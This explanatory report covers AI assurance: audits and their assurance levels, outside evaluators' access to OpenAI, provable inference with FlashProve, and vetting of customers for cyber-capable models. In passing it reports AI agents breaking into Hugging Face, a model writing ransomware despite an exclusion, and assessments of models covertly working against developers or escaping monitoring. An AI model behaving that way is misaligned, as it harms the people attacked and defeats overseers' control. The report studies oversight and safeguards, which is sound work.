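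Some systems need an outside assessment. A notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved to assess products, must examine biometric systems if the provider hasn't fully applied the official technical standards. AI in regulated products goes through the existing procedure for those products. The triage tool may well count as a medical device, in which case it will probably need a notified body too. Certificates from notified bodies last up to four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in regulated products. That is a long time for software that changes monthly, so the Act requires a new assessment after any substantial modification. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

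Under internal control, no independent party repeats the provider's measurements, and no version of the conformity assessment shows how the tool performs on a crowded night in a particular emergency department. The ordinary billing agent probably isn't high-risk, so it needs no conformity assessment.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers the company instead of the product. Auditors from a certification body check whether the company has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, manages its suppliers and corrects problems it finds. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. Certification doesn't require anyone to test the claims agent, so a company with excellent procedures could hold the certificate and sell a mediocre agent. The certificate is still decent evidence that the software company will record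 the hospital group's complaints and follow them up. The hospital group should read the scope statement because the certificate may cover only one department or product line.

### Outside audits and how far to trust them

An outside auditor can test the system and also question the company's account of it. How much the result is worth depends on what the auditor was able to see, and Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) on that basis:

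| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What they could find | Feasible when (estimate of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through the provider's interface, with safety classifiers on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, past incidents, staff in several departments | Negligence, cherry-picked results, a released model that differs from the audited one | Early to mid-2026 |
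| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, plus any process or decision the auditors ask about | Subtle errors, undisclosed training, gradual changes in behaviour | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including the hardware, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception by the company | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

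At AAL-1, the auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. After three weeks, they might report no evidence that a model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. This is useful, but a more skilled tester might have got the model to do more, and the company might have a more dangerous model in training. At AAL-2, the auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, such as by rerunning some of the company's tests. Even then, they are unlikely to catch a company that deliberately deceives them. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for the most capable AI systems in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

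*Frontier AI Auditing* also uses the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of treating a part as the whole. A buyer makes this mistake by taking a good result for a model as a good result for the agent built on it. The paper applies the same reasoning to companies. A provider may protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, and a thief who takes the weights can use them without any of the public service's safeguards.

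Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments or would like to, so it isn't a disinterested source. But its table openly lists what current audits miss, and people who wanted only to sell audits would have less reason to admit that the two most reliable kinds didn't exist yet.

### What OpenAI lets its assessors see

Three of the organisations that employ contributors to the paper have since started working inside OpenAI. After the company's agents broke into the AI firm Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models for safety risks. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, depending on its assessment,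 each can get source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with engineers, and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different stages of training.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. It will assess four claims:

- Training didn't give the models an incentive to do this.
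- Strong tests don't bring the behaviour out.
- The models haven't tried it during OpenAI's internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt.

METR will separately assess alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend, and monitoring. Both assessments focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

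OpenAI places conditions on this access, according to Mother Jones's *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). It can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and it chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved beforehand. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the blogger thezvi, who is more sympathetic, reached a similar verdict. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* praises the choice of assessors and the decision to let them in, but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

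Apollo's right to publish is stronger than those conditions might suggest. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. By contrast, METR (2025) needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of reviewing OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and within OpenAI's guidelines about which recommendations were in scope.

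On the paper's scale, the new assessments probably come closest to AAL-2. They last for months and include access to training data and interviews with staff, but the company being assessed decides much of what the assessors see. Assessors can also have too little time for the amount of material they are given. When outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers.

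OpenAI says the first assessments cover models during training and internal use, so they give a hospital that buys an OpenAI model limited evidence about how it will perform there. They may show whether a model tries to escape its developer's monitoring, which matters to everyone, but not whether it can distinguish a follow-up visit from a first consultation.

### Who chooses the referee

All these arrangements leave the choice of assessor to the company. Some proposals would have governments license the assessors. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have suggested that governments set the outcomes they want and require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Fathom, a US non-profit, promotes a voluntary version in which a government would license "independent verification organisations" after reviewing their methods. Each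 organisation would test developers against its standards and keep checking them, and a developer that passed would get some legal protection if it was later sued. A California bill, SB 813, set out a scheme of this kind when it was introduced in 2025.

This is attractive because private specialists can update a test in weeks, while a legislature may need years. But developers would choose their own verifiers. If five licensed organisations compete for customers, the most lenient one has an advantage, and the others have to relax their standards or lose business. Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities and could go elsewhere if they didn't like the rating. The legal protection makes the problem worse, because a lenient verification would also weaken an injured patient's case in court.

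Supporters reply that the licence changes the incentives, because a verifier whose customers keep causing harm can lose its licence and therefore its whole business. Brundage and colleagues would add standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that has supervised the auditors of US public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, and they call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

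The reply works well where failures are frequent and easy to count. Insurers reject bad claims within weeks, so a verifier that approved poor billing agents would soon be found out. It works badly for rare disasters, because a lenient verifier could collect fees for ten years before anything went wrong. For those risks, it would be safer for the regulator to assign a verifier from the licensed list and pay it from a levy on the industry. Developers could then no longer pick a specialist they trust, but the objection is to letting them choose their own verifier.

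### What the next company in the chain receives

The software company has to certify an agent even though it didn't make the most important component, the model. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date and supply it to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must let those companies understand what the model can and can't do and meet their own duties under the Act.

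Annex XII sets the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is for, and the kinds of system it suits
- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the release date, the ways of getting the model and the relevant software versions
- the architecture and the number of parameters
- the types, formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- how the model works with outside hardware and software, and what a company needs in order to integrate it
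- where applicable, the type and origin of the training data and how the provider selected it

This list is closer to a parts specification than to a certificate because it doesn't include test results or known failures, although the general duty to explain the model's limitations should cover important failures. For the most capable models, the Act requires documentation that includes evaluation results, but providers give it to the authorities on request. Providers may also protect trade secrets, and the Act's relief for open-source models extends to this duty.

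Article 53 documentation also goes only to the software company, not to the hospital group. For high-risk systems, Article 13 requires the provider to give the hospital group instructions for use that cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight. For an ordinary billing agent, the hospital group has to ask for the same information in its contract, and it could reasonably ask for the certificate described above.

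### Leaving a margin for changes

Even complete documentation describes the system as it was when tested, before deployers and integrators changed it. The provider therefore needs the safety margin that Williams and colleagues mention, a gap between the result it measured and the worst result it would accept.

Suppose the software company won't sell an agent that gets more than 4% of codes wrong. In its tests the agent got 2.9% wrong. When the company repeated the tests with a hospital's own letter templates and ten more insurers, the error rate rose to 3.6%, so those changes can go on the permitted list. Fine-tuning on one hospital's old claims raised it to 4.5%, so the certificate rules out fine-tuning. The company should test the permitted changes together as well as separately, because changes that are harmless alone may interact. If it had certified every agent with an error rate just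 under 4%, the first hospital to edit a template could have pushed its agent over the limit without anybody noticing.

For dangerous capabilities, the provider has to consider someone who deliberately modifies the model. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned it as an attacker might, to see whether it would then cross the danger thresholds in the company's safety framework. METR reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. Testing a deliberately worsened version is a sensible way to measure the safety margin, and it is close to essential for open weights, since the provider can't tighten the safeguards after release.

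A provider that sets a wide margin by assuming the worst about every deployer will forbid harmless changes. The hospital group, for example, may end up with an agent that can't use the group's letterhead. The provider can use a narrower margin where it can limit or observe changes, as it can with a model it hosts itself.

### Checking which model answers

The certificate covers the model version of 14 August, but the hospital group can't tell from a reply which model wrote it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a routing service could secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker could tamper with the text on its way out. The reply might still read well. Outside evaluators also can't confirm that the public is getting the model they tested.

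FlashProve is a research prototype that Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, and published on 2 November 2026. It uses a zkSNARK, a short cryptographic proof that somebody carried out a computation correctly. Others can check the proof without seeing the secret data, which here are the model's weights.

The company that runs the model first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that matches only one set of weights. When it answers a request, it can produce a proof that the committed weights generated this reply from this prompt. The customer runs a checking program on the fingerprint, the prompt, the reply and the proof. If a different model produced the reply, the check fails. The proof would support the claims agent's certificate only if whoever tested the model printed the fingerprint on the certificate. Otherwise the proof shows only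 that the same model answers each time, and that model may not be the one that was tested.

The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports the results. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that models process) is about 19 MB, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. The fingerprint takes 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. A hospital's IT department could therefore check proofs without a graphics processor (GPU), the expensive kind of chip on which large models run.

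Producing the proof takes the most computation. It uses 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for running models, needs to process the same text as a prompt. That is still a large improvement on earlier systems. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Jois, Kayman and Ozdemir, 2026) puts the time existing systems take at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. An earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model, according to Anthropic's technical report, while FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one GPU.

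Proving every request would be too expensive, but the hospital group doesn't need that. It could ask for proofs of 1 request in 1,000, chosen at random. Each proof takes 70 to 95 times as much computation as processing the prompt, so this would add an average of 7% to 9.5% to the computation used for prompts. The percentage increase in the provider's whole computing bill would be smaller, because writing the replies also takes GPU time.

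Suppose somebody sends 1% of requests to a substitute. Each random check has a 99% chance of examining a genuine reply. The chance that all 300 checks examine genuine replies is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution. Checking those 300 proofs would take the hospital group about an hour and a half.

Collecting the 300 checks takes longer. If the agent calls the model four times per claim and files 5,000 claims a week, it makes 20,000 weekly requests, which gives 20 checks. The hospital group would need 15 weeks to reach 300. The software company could pool the checks of 50 such hospitals and get there in about two days, if the substitution affects them all equally. Rarer substitution is much harder to find. If only 1 request in 1,000 goes to the wrong model, 300 checks have about a one-in-four chance of catching it.

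The method also works only if the hospital group chooses which replies to check after receiving them, because a provider that knew in advance could send just those requests to the right model. A provider that refuses to prove a chosen reply, or keeps having technical trouble doing so, should count as having failed.

FlashProve isn't ready for this job yet. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists the limits given in Anthropic's technical report. The prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens, perhaps 750 English words, and the claims agent would fill that with its instructions and half a patient record. It works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their parameters for each token. It hides a model's weights but not its architecture, and someone who measured how long each proof takes might learn something about the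 weights.

A more awkward limit is that FlashProve only proves the output of a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers and always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Commercial services normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently, and often choose words partly at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the team compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number model's first choices, and none matched at every position. A hospital that insisted on exact matches would therefore accuse an honest provider every time. The provider could avoid this by serving the whole-number version to everyone. The check could instead allow some deviation, but that would weaken the guarantee and might let through a model closely related to the certified one.

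The software itself needs checking too. The team used Lean, a program for verifying mathematical proofs, to prove the security properties of the protocol and a slow version of the checker. The fast version gave the same results as the slow one in every test, but it has not been proved secure. Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code match. It has released the code as an unmaintained research project and hasn't announced plans to add it to its commercial services.

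Even a perfect proof would cover only the model. It couldn't show that the software company had kept instruction file 31 or that a clerk had read the expensive claims. The proof also has to come from the company that runs the model, so on Amazon Bedrock the hospital group would depend on AWS for it rather than on the model's provider.

Cheaper checks are available in the meantime. At AAL-2, auditors build a statistical signature of the model they examined and compare it with the model on sale. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes another check, recomputation, in which an independent party reruns the same request and compares the results. That party needs a trusted copy of the weights, which providers guard closely, and the original prompt, which in this case contains a patient's diagnosis. An auditor could use invented patients instead, as long as the provider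 can't tell them from real ones.

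## Checking a deployer before granting access

The claims agent was certified on the assumption that a clerk approves every appeal. Testing the software cannot show whether the buyer employs any clerks, so somebody has to check the buyer as well. A brief check is enough for a billing agent, but a check may be the main thing keeping criminals from getting a model that can break into computer networks. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI built elaborate checks for customers who work in cybersecurity.

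### Four questions about an applicant

To verify a deployer, a provider has to answer four separate questions rather than make a single judgement about whether the customer is trustworthy. An applicant can do well on three of the questions and badly on the other.

| Question | Usual evidence | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the organisation exist? | Legal name, address and business registration number | A shell company exists too |
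| May this person act for it? | Photo ID and a live selfie; an email address at the company's domain; admin rights over its account | A real employee may apply without the company's permission |
| Is the purpose legitimate? | A description of the work, accreditations, client references, a record of reporting vulnerabilities | The description may be false, or stop being true |
| Can it keep the access secure? | Sign-in methods, rules for devices, background checks on staff, security certificates | Much of this is the applicant's own word |

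A Know Your Business (KYB) check confirms that an organisation legally exists and that the applicant may act for it. Anthropic and OpenAI both use an outside company, Persona, for this. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the applicant needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Persona keeps the images. Anthropic doesn't accept employee badges, so the ID proves who the applicant is but not that they work for the organisation. Honest applicants can fail because of a blurry photo or a mistyped registration number, but they get several attempts.

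A deployer's purpose is the hardest thing to establish, because a security tester and a criminal both ask a model for a way into a server and proof that it works. The tester has the server owner's written permission, but the model may never receive it and couldn't authenticate it anyway. Providers therefore look for a track record that would take a criminal a long time to fake.

An honest applicant with poor security is a problem too, because whoever steals its password gets the same access. The hospital group could pass some checks and fail others. It obviously exists and its purpose is clear, but a billing manager might have signed up from a personal email address without telling anyone, and the IT department might share one login among 40 people.

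### From bank accounts to AI models

AI companies took the idea of checking customers from banking. US law requires banks to know who their customers are, and Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, divides this duty into three parts. The bank verifies a customer's identity before opening an account. It works out what normal activity looks like for that customer, so that a florist who suddenly moves $2 million stands out. It also examines high-risk customers more closely and keeps monitoring them. Helton, a security practitioner, sees elements of all three in Anthropic's checks on cybersecurity users. The checks are similar, but regulators write the rules for banks, inspect whether banks follow them and fine those that don't, while AI providers mostly write their own rules and nobody inspects how well they apply them.

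In October 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar scheme for compute providers, which rent out the chips that developers use to train AI models. These providers would identify any customer who rented more than a set amount of computing power and report high-risk cases to the US government. The aim was to find people who might build a dangerous model. Checks on model access are meant to find the much larger group of people who might misuse a model that somebody else has built.

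According to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*, OpenAI began asking for government ID in April 2025 under a scheme called Verified Organization. Customers could unlock some of its more advanced models once a person behind the account had shown an ID. This made it harder for banned users to return under a new name, but it covered little about a customer's purpose or security. The cybersecurity programmes of 2026 include questions about both.

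### One firm's application to Anthropic

Penetration testers break into computer systems with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before attackers do. A hypothetical firm of 12 testers in Leeds, whose clients include hospitals, applies to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program because Claude keeps refusing to help it write exploits, code that uses a flaw to get into a system. Anthropic relaunched the programme on 6 October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that the relaunch merged an older verification scheme with Project Glasswing, which had let organisations that secure critical software use Anthropic's strongest cyber models.

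These were the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) in early December:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking whether a vulnerability is real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight systems |
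| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though high demand was causing delays | None; Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government |
| Security controls the applicant vouches for | Multi-factor sign-in; API keys replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant sign-in; API keys replaced every seven days; company-domain accounts; devices the organisation controls; limits on outgoing network traffic; background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |

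(An API key is a long password that a program sends with each request. With single sign-on, employees reach all their work tools through one login that the company runs.)

The Leeds firm wants Red Team Access. An admin submits one application for the whole company, from the account in which the testers will use Claude, because approval doesn't carry over to the firm's other accounts. The admin goes through the identity check and describes the firm's work. Next comes proof that it really tests systems for a living. An established firm can offer any one of these in its own name:

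- an accreditation such as CREST or the UK government's CHECK scheme
- full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident-response teams
- a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities
- a listing among the organisations that may add entries to that catalogue

The Leeds firm has none of them, so it applies through a route for smaller firms. It needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, and two testers with recognised certificates in offensive security. It also has to supply a redacted contract or test report, or a client reference, from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers evidence that its reviewers can look up themselves, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

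This route is fair to small firms, but it's also the one a patient criminal would choose. Anyone can buy a dormant company that is several years old. A redacted test report is easy to invent because the redactions hide what a reviewer would want to verify. The two certificates are harder to fake if Anthropic checks them with the issuer and confirms that the named testers work there.

A firm that qualifies for Defense Access gets it while waiting for approval for the higher tier. Once Anthropic approves the higher tier, the firm's admin must activate it by assigning it to a workspace in the developer console. A workspace is a separate area with its own members, and the firm can't use its default workspace for this. Only people on the team named in the application may join. Every admin of the firm's account counts towards the 75-person limit, and if the total exceeds that limit, all the firm's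 workspaces lose the special access until the total comes back down.

Approval also covers only internal use, which seriously limits a testing firm. Internal use means security work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. It also includes bug bounty research, in which people look for flaws in other companies' products under published rules, as long as the firm does it independently and not for a client. Testing a client's systems, such as a hospital's network, requires a separate approval for each service the firm offers. The rule makes some sense, because Anthropic has checked the firm but not its clients.

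Every tier still prohibits some requests, including those for mass destruction of data, extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which knock a system offline by flooding it with traffic. The programme doesn't relax safeguards in other fields such as biology. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies.

A test by Anthropic shows how much a model's ability to carry out hacking tasks depends on the access tier a deployer is granted. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the company gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each, under the safeguards of different tiers. Without the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46 at some point, and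 the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68%. Its success rate without safeguards was nearly the same, at 67.6%, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

A criminal who got Red Team Access would have nearly the model's full hacking ability, although ten challenges are a small sample and Anthropic still blocks some actions in real time, such as deploying ransomware. A criminal who got only Defense Access would have much less of that ability, so it's reasonable for Anthropic to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and spend weeks on those for Red Team Access.

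### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak Access, also known as Trusted Access for Cyber. Its Blue tier is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches, and its Red tier is for advanced, authorised security testing. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona emails the company's contact to complete the KYB check, and OpenAI then does its own eligibility and suitability checks. It decides on Blue and Red separately, so a company with Blue can't assume it will get Red.

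OpenAI considers each applicant's identity, risk and intended use, and how much they could strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. It warns that buying a contract doesn't guarantee access. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and Anthropic similarly limits them to Defense Access.

Anthropic offers its strongest models in all three tiers and varies only the safeguards, while OpenAI varies the models too. A customer with Blue gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires a further approval on top of Red. OpenAI's approach limits the damage from a mistaken Blue approval, but defenders with Blue can't get past the standard safeguards on the newest models, even for work that Anthropic would allow under Defense Access.

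Companies with Red must enforce single sign-on wherever they use it. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default also requires an IP allowlist, a list of the network addresses from which it will accept API requests. Someone who stole an API key would still have to send requests from the company's own network.

Daybreak's controls are off until an owner of the company's account turns them on for particular people or projects. Anyone who uses Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, through a ChatGPT login must also turn on a setting before making a request. As a result, many approved users contact support because they are still getting refusals. The default is still sensible because OpenAI has approved a company rather than each of its 3,000 employees, most of whom never need to write an exploit.

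Daybreak also has an internal-use rule, which excludes security services that a company sells to others. OpenAI allows customers to test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but it sends companies with outward-facing work to a separate partner programme. The Leeds firm would therefore face much the same obstacle as it does at Anthropic.

### How strict the check should be

A provider can't put every customer through a two-week review, and most customers don't warrant one. How strict the review is should depend on how much more harm someone could do with the system than without it.

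The billing agent is near the bottom of the scale. A fraudster could use it to file false claims, but he would first have to get insurers to accept him as a hospital, and people who manage that have been filing false claims without AI for decades. A registration number and a company payment card would be enough to grant access. A model that can plan and carry out a network attack is near the top, because it gives a mediocre criminal skills he would otherwise have to hire someone for.

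The form of access also matters. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to a model, because they can try to steer it. The risk is much lower if they receive only a particular output, such as a patch. Anthropic therefore lets ordinary Enterprise customers scan their own code with Claude Mythos 5 through a security product that returns findings and suggested fixes but accepts no free-form prompts. This is a good way to help a hospital that would never get through a Red Team review. It still carries risk, because a detailed list of flaws also helps an attacker, and the arrangement relies on customers scanning only code they own.

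A provider should also be stricter when it can't undo a mistake. If it hands over the weights, as it might to a defence ministry, the check before delivery is the only one it controls.

### What error rates do to the outcome

Checks can approve malicious applicants and refuse honest ones, and when few applicants are malicious, most of those refused may be honest. To illustrate with assumed rates, suppose 10,000 organisations apply and 1% of them, or 100, are malicious. If the check catches 90% of the malicious organisations and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones, it refuses 90 malicious organisations and 495 honest ones.

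| | Refused | Admitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 refusals, about 15%, are correct. The other 85% are refusals of honest organisations, even though the check approves 95% of honest applicants. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that an applicant is malicious, and a provider shouldn't hold it against the applicant or report it to others as a sign of malice.

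The check still cuts the malicious share from one in 100 applicants to about one in 940 of those admitted. Whether admitting ten malicious deployers is tolerable depends on which system they can use. Insurers can deal with ten fraudsters using a billing agent, but ten ransomware gangs with an unrestricted hacking model could shut down a lot of hospitals.

A stricter check might catch 99% of malicious applicants but wrongly refuse 20% of honest ones. It would admit one malicious organisation instead of ten, but refuse 1,485 more honest ones, or 165 for each additional malicious applicant it stopped. The stricter check is worthwhile only if the average malicious admission does more than 165 times as much harm as the average wrongful refusal. If a wrongful refusal costs a security firm $10,000 in lost work, the break-even point is $1.65 million in harm per malicious admission. A serious attack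 on a hospital easily costs more than that, but most billing frauds don't.

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's programme pages give error rates for the real checks, and nor do the press reports on them. The hacking challenges tested the safeguards in each tier but not the vetting. Helton joined an earlier version of Anthropic's programme in April 2026, a few days after registering, and said the verification "wasn't exactly robust". His approval excluded ransomware, but Claude Code wrote some for him anyway. This is one person's experience, and it predates the tiers.

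Some users also report wrongful refusals. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, an existing member opened a new account, passed the identity check and then learned that the account was unverified or ineligible. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, another user got into Daybreak Blue and lost access a day later without explanation. People with working accounts have little reason to post, so these complaints can't show how common the problem is.

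Providers could fairly easily measure how often they admit malicious applicants and refuse legitimate ones. With the provider's consent but without the reviewers' knowledge, an outside firm could submit 100 applications from invented companies. If ten were approved, the true approval rate for malicious applicants would probably be between 5% and 18%, at least for those no better at deceiving reviewers than the testers. To measure wrongful refusals, a second team could re-examine a random sample of refused applications in depth. Both rates would be worth publishing.

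### Promises, stolen accounts and insiders

An applicant who deserved approval may become a danger months later, and some applicants never met the conditions. When the Leeds firm applies for Red Team Access, it attests that its security controls are in place. Anthropic can check some of these directly. For example, its console checks a workspace's settings for API keys and keeps the workspace inactive until they meet the requirements. But Anthropic can't see whether the firm ran background checks on its testers, and its programme page doesn't mention inspections. A firm that is short of time may attest to a control that it plans to put in place later.

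The rules can also be hard to follow because they conflict. On its programme page, Anthropic tells applicants for Red Team Access to replace API keys every seven days, but in its setup instructions it tells the same customers to turn the keys off altogether. A firm could therefore honestly attest that it follows one rule while breaking the other.

Providers should use technical means to enforce whatever requirements they can, and ask deployers for evidence that they meet the rest. An auditor's report on background checks would be better evidence than a ticked box, although it would be a greater expense for a 12-person firm than for a bank.

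#### Passkeys and stolen accounts

A thief who steals an approved account gets its access without being checked. Passwords are easy to steal by phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into entering one on a fake website. A passkey replaces the password with two linked cryptographic keys, a private one on the user's device and a public one held by the website. At sign-in, the website sends a random challenge and the device signs it with the private key. The device signs only for the genuine web address, so a fake site gets nothing it can use. Some passkeys sync between a person's devices through an online account, but a hardware-backed passkey stays on one physical device, often a small USB key, so a thief has to steal that device.

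OpenAI requires such keys from individual members of its cyber programme. Reports differ on when the requirement began, probably because there were two successive rules, one in June and a tougher one in September. *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), published on 30 April, announced that individuals who used OpenAI's most permissive cyber models would have to turn on a stricter account setting from 1 June. Help Net Security's *OpenAI requires stronger authentication for users of its most powerful AI models* gives the same date. That setting accepted passkeys stored in software. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gives 1 September for the hardware requirement, and Yubico (2026), which sells the keys, announced that day that it was in force. Mitchell's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access*, published on 13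 July, also gave the September deadline, but Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users*, described hardware keys as already compulsory on 16 July.

The stricter setting also blocks the usual trick for getting around a strong login, pretending to have lost access. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* explains that the setting disables recovery by email and text message, and that support staff can't reset the account. To recover the account, the user has to enter a recovery key saved earlier and then wait 48 hours. Someone who loses both the passkeys and the recovery keys may lose the account permanently.

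Company-managed accounts can't use this setting. Organisations could instead attest that their single sign-on resists phishing, but this is again a promise that nobody inspects. The restriction also affected the forum user who had passed the identity check and still couldn't get in. His work address wasn't eligible for the setting, so OpenAI's support staff had suggested he open a personal account.

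Passkeys protect people who sign in, but a program that uses an API key doesn't use a passkey. Anyone who finds the key in a published file can use it from anywhere, unless the provider has restricted it to certain network addresses. A seven-day limit on the key gives a thief at most a week to use it. Anthropic will stop accepting API keys for Defense Access from 15 December 2026 and recommends workload identity federation instead. With this method, a program proves its identity through its company's own systems and gets a credential that soon expires, so a thief can use it only briefly.

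#### Changed purposes and insiders

A provider approves an applicant as it is on the day of the review. Suppose a new owner buys the Leeds firm and moves it into selling break-in tools to private investigators. The registration number, the testers' certificates and the passkeys would all still be valid. Anthropic reserves the right to review access at any time, but its programme page gives no renewal date. It would be safer for approvals to expire each year, or sooner if the company's owner or line of business changes, just as the claims agent's certificate expires when somebody changes the software.

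Insiders are harder to deal with because one employee can misuse the access without anything changing at the organisation. A tester with a clean record and gambling debts could use his firm's access to break into a company that never hired the firm. The caps on users help a little. If one tester in 1,000 would abuse the access in a given year (an invented figure), a team of 75 would have about a 7% chance of including at least one, and a team of 25 about 2.5%. Background checks will turn up past convictions but miss people who have yet to offend. The employer is better placed than the provider to notice abuse by such people, because it can compare its client list with what its testers asked the model to attack.

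### The objection to private gatekeepers

These checks let two private companies decide who may use some of the best tools for defending computer networks. Small and foreign organisations have the most to lose. A two-person firm may be as skilled as a bank but lack the bank's compliance officer and the certificates that reviewers like. OpenAI also considers how far an applicant could strengthen the wider ecosystem, which seems likely to favour the bank. Both companies sell security products, so some of the applicants they judge may be competitors.

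Foreign applicants face obstacles that better paperwork can't remove. In October, Anthropic listed reasons for refusing access, including an organisation's legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It could therefore refuse an honest security firm because the government of the firm's country can seize such access. OpenAI has also tightened its restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions, according to the FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*. Review by the US government makes Specialized Access even more delicate for applicants such as a European electricity grid. Attackers can download open-weight models without applying for access.

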